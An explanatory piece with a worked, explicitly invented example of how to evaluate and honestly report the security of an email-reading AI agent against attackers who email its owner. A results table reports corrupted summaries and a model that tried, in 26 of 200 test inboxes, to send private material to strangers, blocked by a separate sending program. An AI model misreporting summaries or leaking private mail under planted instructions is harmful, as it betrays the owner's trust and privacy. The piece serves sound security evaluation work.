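Suppose a company is about to release an agent that reads its owner's email, writes summaries and sends replies. The attacker class is everyone who can email the owner. These attackers know how the agent works and can buy a copy to practise on for as long as they like, but they can't see the model's parameters or the owner's other mail. Each can send the owner up to three messages.

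The company worries that the agent might hide or misreport an email in its summary, or send private material to a stranger. To prevent such leaks, a separate program holds any message to an address outside the owner's approved list until the owner confirms it. The agent can't edit the list, open links or load images, and the company has a formal proof that the program's code enforces the rule.

The evaluators test the agent on 200 inboxes that were not used in training. Two trained attackers and a team of 20 people each send one message to every inbox, after practising on copies. The results are invented.

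| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted weaknesses found by the main attacker | 9 of 10 |
| Summaries corrupted by the main attacker, best of five training runs | 8 inboxes (4%) |
| The same attacker with 50, 100, 200 and 400 practice drafts per inbox | 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% |
| Summaries corrupted by a second attacker, which writes calendar invitations | 14 inboxes (7%) |
| Summaries corrupted by human testers with full information | 20 inboxes (10%) |
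| Summaries corrupted by at least one of the three | 30 inboxes (15%) |
| Inboxes where the model tried to send private material to a stranger | 26 (13%) |
| Messages to strangers that left without the owner's approval | 0 |

An opponent who knew all three methods could send all three messages, so the combined 15 percent is a fair estimate of what someone in the attacker class can already do. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 11 to 21 percent and accounts only for chance in which inboxes were chosen. The main attacker passed most of its check with planted weaknesses but found barely a quarter as many vulnerable inboxes as the three methods together. Its success was still rising when the practice budget ran out.

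The advanced AI attacker corrupted 4 percent of the summaries, and the company's own testers corrupted more. The results therefore don't support a claim that attackers can corrupt at most 4 percent.

A defensible version would be longer: "Attackers who could send three messages and practise on their own copy corrupted the summary in 30 of 200 test inboxes. We expect better attackers to corrupt more, and we have no upper limit for this harm. The agent cannot email an address outside the approved list unless the owner confirms it. This holds even if an attacker controls the model, provided the sending program runs as designed and the attacker cannot change the list." The limit on outside emails comes from the sending program. The model tried to send private material to strangers in 26 inboxes, and a better attacker could raise that number, but the program would still block those emails unless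 the owner confirmed them. The statement does not rule out private material reaching an approved contact.

The company's lawyers might prefer to say that no AI system is perfectly secure and that some attacks may succeed in some circumstances. That is true of every email agent, including one that forwards tax documents to anyone who asks. In advice that AISI summarises, France's evaluation institute tells evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. No test result could change the lawyers' statement. Someone who read the defensible version could let the agent draft replies but still read the emails about contract deadlines themselves.
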